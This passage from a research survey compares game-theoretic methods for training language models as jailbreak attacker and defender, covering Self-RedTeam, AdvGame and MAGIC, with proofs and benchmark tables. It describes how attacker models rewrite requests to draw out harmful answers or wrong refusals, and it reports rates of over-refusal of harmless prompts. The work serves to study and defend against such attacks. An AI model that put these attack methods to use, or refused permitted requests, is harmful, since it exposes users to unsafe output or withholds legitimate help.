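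### Other uses of partial knowledge

A learner can sometimes manage without knowing the other player's goals by choosing which features the model uses. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of an insurer who predicts claims from a car's colour and its number of safety features. Repainting the car changes the prediction but not the risk, while installing safety features changes both. If the model does not use colour, the driver can lower the premium only by becoming safer. For two common types of goals, Kühne and colleagues prove that a set of features chosen so that its relation to the outcome stays the same whatever the other player does is at least as good as using only the direct causes. The learner has to know which features the other player can alter, or learn this from data collected under different conditions. The approach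 would not help much against the attacks above, because those attackers can change every pixel.

The learner can also benefit from the attacker's uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the learner publishes a set of possible classifiers and keeps secret which one it will use. For example, a firm might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so cautious applicants have to prepare for both. When people know the classifier, their changes can only lower its accuracy. With the right amount of ambiguity, accuracy can exceed the best that the same type of classifier achieves when nobody changes anything, because the ambiguity discourages only some people from adapting. Too much ambiguity discourages everyone, and the benefit disappears.

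Work on image classifiers reaches similar conclusions about narrow goals, with stronger evidence. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) trained networks to resist confusions between broad categories, because mistaking a pedestrian for a car is worse than mistaking a car for a bus. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) rate how harmful it is to mistake each class for each other class. Their classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the predictions. They use the vote shares to calculate a distance within which, with high confidence, no change to the image can cause a seriously harmful error.

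When the only harmful error on CIFAR-10 was mistaking one particular class for another, Xin and colleagues certified 92.4% of the relevant images against changes of length 0.5. The best method that treats all errors alike certified 58.0%, at a similar overall accuracy. When every error on one class was harmful, the figures were 54.8% and 27.3%. These results don't depend on how good a simulated attacker is, so they are firmer evidence than accuracies under attack that focusing on a few errors makes a network more robust to them.

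The costs reveal less about attackers' goals, because it is not clear whose costs they are. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines them as harm to whoever deploys the model. Xin and colleagues also take a cost of zero to mean that an attacker has little reason to cause the error. If the same numbers represent both harm to the learner and gain to the attacker, the game is zero-sum again, with some errors weighted more heavily. In their test on photographs of skin lesions, missing a malignant lesion costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which reflects the danger to the patient. Someone who wanted to bill an insurer for unnecessary treatment would prefer the false alarm, which this weighting does least to prevent.

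## Language models trained as attacker and defender, 2022 to 2026

A language model can wrongly answer a dangerous request, as a spam filter can deliver spam, or wrongly refuse a harmless one, as a filter can block an invoice. Developers look for such failures by red-teaming, or writing prompts meant to provoke them. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Perez and co-authors automated red-teaming in 2022 by training one language model to write prompts that made another respond badly. A classifier for toxic text supplied the reward.

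Developers can then retrain the second model on those prompts, train a new attacker against the result, and repeat. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) calls this alternation inefficient and potentially unstable. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers specialise in beating an outdated defender, while the defender lags behind the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues had observed similar cycling in their spam game. In 2025 the Paulus and Liu groups both proposed training the attacker and defender together, but with different rewards.

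### A zero-sum game with one model

In Self-RedTeam, the system that Liu and colleagues built, a single language model plays both roles. As attacker, it receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to provoke an error, while keeping its intent. As defender, it sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. A classifier then judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. With two positive numbers, $h$ for harm and $r$ for refusals, the defender's rewards are:

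| Answer | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | $h+r$ | $h-r$ |
| Safe answer, no refusal | $h-r$ | $h+r$ |
| Harmful answer | $-h-r$ | $r-h$ |

The attacker receives the negative of this reward. Both roles also earn a bonus for using the correct format, and the attacker earns another for keeping the request in its original category.

Liu and colleagues proved that the defender is safe in any Nash equilibrium of a simplified version. Let $\dot x$ be the prompt, $a$ the answer, and $\pi_G$ and $\pi_L$ the strategies of attacker and defender. The reward $R$ is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and the players solve

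$$\min_{\pi_G}\ \max_{\pi_L}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(\dot x,a)\big]$$

Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so its equilibrium strategy must hold the defender's average reward to −1. But the defender could average at least 0 by refusing everything, so its strategy is not a best response and cannot be part of an equilibrium. This assumes that refusing never earns a negative reward. Liu and colleagues set the reward for a refusal at zero because it is safe but unhelpful.

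The rewards used in training penalise refusing a harmless prompt. If $r>h$, that refusal earns a negative reward, so the proof can no longer rely on a defender that refuses everything. It can instead use a defender that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers harmless ones, which earns the highest possible reward, $h+r$, on every prompt. The equilibrium defender must then also average $h+r$, and it must earn this on every prompt, because the attacker would exploit any prompt on which the defender earned less. Since every unsafe answer earns less than $h+r$, the guarantee holds for any positive $h$ and $r$.

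Liu and colleagues also reinterpret their extra reward terms as constraints on the players and say that the theorem applies unchanged. Under one of these constraints, the defender may not refuse harmless prompts. This rules out the defender that their proof relies on, which refuses everything, but still allows one that refuses only harmful prompts.

The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one. It is also weaker if the defender randomises, as language models usually do, because the argument then bounds only the average reward for each prompt. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter solution, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe answer with a non-negative reward, every answer this defender might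 give is safe. In all these results, "safe" means safe according to the reward.

### Separate models and the gibberish argument

Paulus and colleagues built AdvGame, which trains the attacker and the defender as separate models. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and that shared weights may lead the attacker to stop attacking. They also reject giving the two models opposite rewards.

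Their judge is another language model, which picks the better of two answers. For a harmless request, that is the answer that complies more fully; for a harmful one, it is the answer that deflects more skilfully, for example by offering safe information on a related subject. Gibberish neither complies nor deflects, so an attacker that receives the negative of the defender's reward can win just by provoking it. Paulus and colleagues consider this too easy a task to produce a robust defender.

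They instead swap the two standards for the attacker, which earns its reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. It then has to make the defender mistake one category for the other. Suppose that the judge gave answers to a harmful request the following scores:

| Answer | Defender | Attacker, opposite reward | Attacker, swapped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0 | 0 | 10 |
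| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 1 |

With the opposite reward, the attacker does equally well with compliance and gibberish. With the swapped reward, it prefers compliance.

AdvGame is still close to zero-sum. If every answer either fully complied or fully deflected, swapping the standards would exactly reverse the defender's preferences. The attacker also works against the defender on harmless requests, whereas the honest senders in Nash logistic regression want the same outcome as the filter.

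The gibberish argument applies to a judge that grades the quality of an answer, but much less to the rewards in Self-RedTeam. If the classifier labels gibberish as safe and not a refusal, the defender earns $h-r$ on a harmful prompt and the full $h+r$ on a harmless one. On a harmful prompt, the attacker does better when the defender responds with gibberish than when it refuses, but better still when it gives a harmful answer. The greater danger is that these rewards give the defender no reason to answer harmless prompts well.

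Bullwinkel and colleagues keep the players' main rewards opposed without rewarding the attacker for gibberish answers. The attacker succeeds only if the defender's answer is on topic and either harmful or detailed. The defender's main reward is one minus the attacker's success score, so a gibberish answer counts as a win for the defender. The defender is also rewarded for helpful answers to separate harmless requests that the attacker does not influence, and the attacker for well-constructed prompts. In the single-prompt version, each of these extra rewards depends on one player alone, so the underlying game belongs to Moulin and Vial's strategically zero-sum class.

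*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) argues that giving the attacker and defender opposite rewards protects against degenerate solutions, because their rewards cannot both rise at once.

### The claim of a unique equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues penalise each model for moving away from a reference model, normally its own state before training. Let $x$ be the original request and $y$ its category, harmful or harmless. With $\pi_L^0$ for the reference model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the defender solves

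$$\max_{\pi_L}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_L(y,x,\dot x,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_L(a\mid\dot x)}{\pi_L^0(a\mid\dot x)}\right]$$

and the attacker solves a similar problem for its prompts. The penalties make each player's problem strongly concave, so each has exactly one best response, much as regularisers ensured in the Nash prediction game. Paulus and colleagues then reason in two steps. The defender's best response to a given prompt does not depend on the attacker, so there is only one optimal defender. The attacker has only one best response to that defender, so the equilibrium is unique.

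The first step would be correct if the defender saw the original request and its category. But it sees only the prompt, and has to weigh all the requests that could have led to it, like the filter of Dalvi and colleagues. Its best response is

$$\pi_L^*(a\mid\dot x)\ \propto\ \pi_L^0(a\mid\dot x)\,\exp\left(\frac1\beta\sum_{x,y}P_G(x,y\mid\dot x)\,R_L(y,x,\dot x,a)\right)$$

The probability $P_G(x,y\mid\dot x)$ depends on how often the attacker turns each request into this prompt, so the defender's best response depends on the attacker. Suppose the defender earns 1 for complying with a harmless request or deflecting a harmful one and 0 otherwise, the reference model complies or deflects with equal probability, and $\beta=0.1$, the value Paulus and colleagues used. The best defender then complies 88% of the time if 60% of the requests behind a prompt are harmless, and 12% of the time if 40%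 are.

Paulus and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the trained defender has to infer the category from the prompt, while their equilibrium defender depends on the original request. Their uniqueness argument therefore applies to a game in which the defender has more information than it does in training.

The game they actually train can have several equilibria. For example, suppose there are two equally likely requests on different subjects, and two ambiguous wordings that each fit both. Both players earn 1 if the answer is on the right subject and 0 otherwise, and both reference models choose at random. At $\beta=0.1$ there are three equilibria. In one, the first wording almost always stands for the first request, and in another it almost always stands for the second. In the third, the wording gives no information about the request, and the defender is right half the time. Only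 the third remains once $\beta$ reaches 0.5. A defender that saw the request would have a single best response at any positive $\beta$.

The example is artificial, and the original claim would hold if no prompt could stand for two requests that call for different answers. AdvGame helps prevent this by checking that each prompt keeps the meaning of its request, but the attacker's reward encourages prompts that make the category unclear. Self-RedTeam avoids this problem because its classifier judges the rewritten prompt itself. Wen and colleagues reward or penalise refusals in training according to the category of the original request, so their defender faces the same uncertainty.

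### Safety and usefulness

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer fell from 86.4% to 48.9% on the WildJailbreak collection and from 27.8% to 16.1% on the HarmBench collection. The model still answered 97.9% of harmless prompts written to look harmful, compared with 99.2% before training.

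Paulus and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of adversarial prompts that produced a harmful answer. The next gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered, and Arena-Hard measures the general quality of its answers:

| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless prompts answered | Arena-Hard |
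|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 41.0 |

AdvGame makes Qwen much safer but slightly increases refusals. The Llama model trained with AdvGame refuses or deflects almost a third of the harmless prompts, and it does worse on DAN than the one trained with Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues blame the weaker Llama attacker, which produces too few kinds of suspicious-looking harmless prompts for the defender to learn from.

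AdvGame's advantage on Qwen also depends on the attack. Against two automated methods that adapt to the model and write readable prompts, its defender gave harmful answers in 7.2% and 10.0% of cases, compared with 37.2% and 40.3% for Self-RedTeam. Against a third method, which produces unreadable prompts, the rate was 25.3% for AdvGame and 23.4% for Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues had designed AdvGame for readable prompts only.

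The Self-RedTeam figures may understate how well the method works. Paulus and colleagues retrained the Llama version from public code, and it answered 72.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with the 93.6% that Liu and colleagues report for their own version. For Qwen, Paulus and colleagues used the released model, which showed no improvement on DAN. Wen and colleagues also found almost no improvement in the released model, with 32.3% of answers harmful compared with 32.7% for the original model, but Liu and colleagues report a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. The groups used different judges, which may explain part of these gaps.

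### What accounts for the difference

AdvGame and Self-RedTeam differ in their rewards, in whether the players share weights, and in the type of feedback. None of the experiments by these two groups, Wen and colleagues or Bullwinkel and colleagues changes only the reward structure. The closest is a version of AdvGame that replaces the judge's comparisons with numerical scores and uses a training algorithm similar to Self-RedTeam's. It still differs from Self-RedTeam in both rewards and weight sharing. These are the percentages of harmful answers for Qwen2.5-7B:

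| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame, scores and similar algorithm | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame, scores turned into comparisons | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame, no averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| AdvGame, attacker trained only in format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, full version | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

If the second row is treated as the intermediate step, separate models and swapped rewards can account for at most 1.9 of the 12.1 points between the two systems on HarmBench and at most 18.8 of the 32.6 on WildJailbreak. The full version of AdvGame generates its training texts with a running average of each model's recent weights. Without this average (fourth row), AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three collections, even though it keeps the swapped rewards, the separate models and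 the comparisons.

Training the attacker to succeed makes little difference on HarmBench and a larger one on the other two collections. Liu and colleagues ran the corresponding test on Qwen2.5-7B. The rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 56.6% after training on fixed attacks and 48.9% after self-play, while the rate on HarmBench was about 16% with both methods.

The results of Wen and colleagues also suggest that swapped rewards are not essential. They use separate attacker and defender models but keep the rewards for safety and refusals exactly opposed. On Qwen2.5-7B, they report 5.5% harmful answers on HarmBench and 19.8% on WildJailbreak, compared with 23.7% and 44.2% for Self-RedTeam, and their model answers 96.8% of the harmless prompts. However, they also prepared the attacker with worked examples and used a different training algorithm. The classifier that supplied their training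 rewards also graded these tests, which may favour their model. When GPT-4o judged a different set of HarmBench tests, their defender still did better than Self-RedTeam against all five automated attacks, but gave harmful answers in 11% to 55% of cases.

Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the attacker and defender opposed main rewards and came close to AdvGame's results on HarmBench. Their Qwen2.5-7B defender gave harmful answers to 8.1% of the prompts after training against an attacker of the same size, and to 4.7% after training against one twice as large. On WildJailbreak, its rates were 31.7% and 21.2%, much higher than AdvGame's 8.5%. They took the AdvGame figures from the AdvGame paper, and their own measurements of the original model differ from that paper's, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

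### Keeping the attacks varied

Training the attacker and defender together can help the attacker keep finding new weaknesses, but does not guarantee it. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. But the attackers that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained narrowed to a few approaches even when the defender was learning too, which may explain the defender's weak results on DAN.

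*DACE* (2026) uses the same game as Wen and colleagues but adds a reward for varied attacks. A defender that adapts to the latest attacks can become vulnerable again to earlier ones it had learned to resist, as the spam filters of Dalvi and colleagues did, so *DACE* also retrains the defender on earlier attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker against several defenders at once, which produced more varied attacks than training against a single defender. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) also trains the judge, using labels that several expert judges decide by majority vote, so the standard for rewarding both players changes during training.
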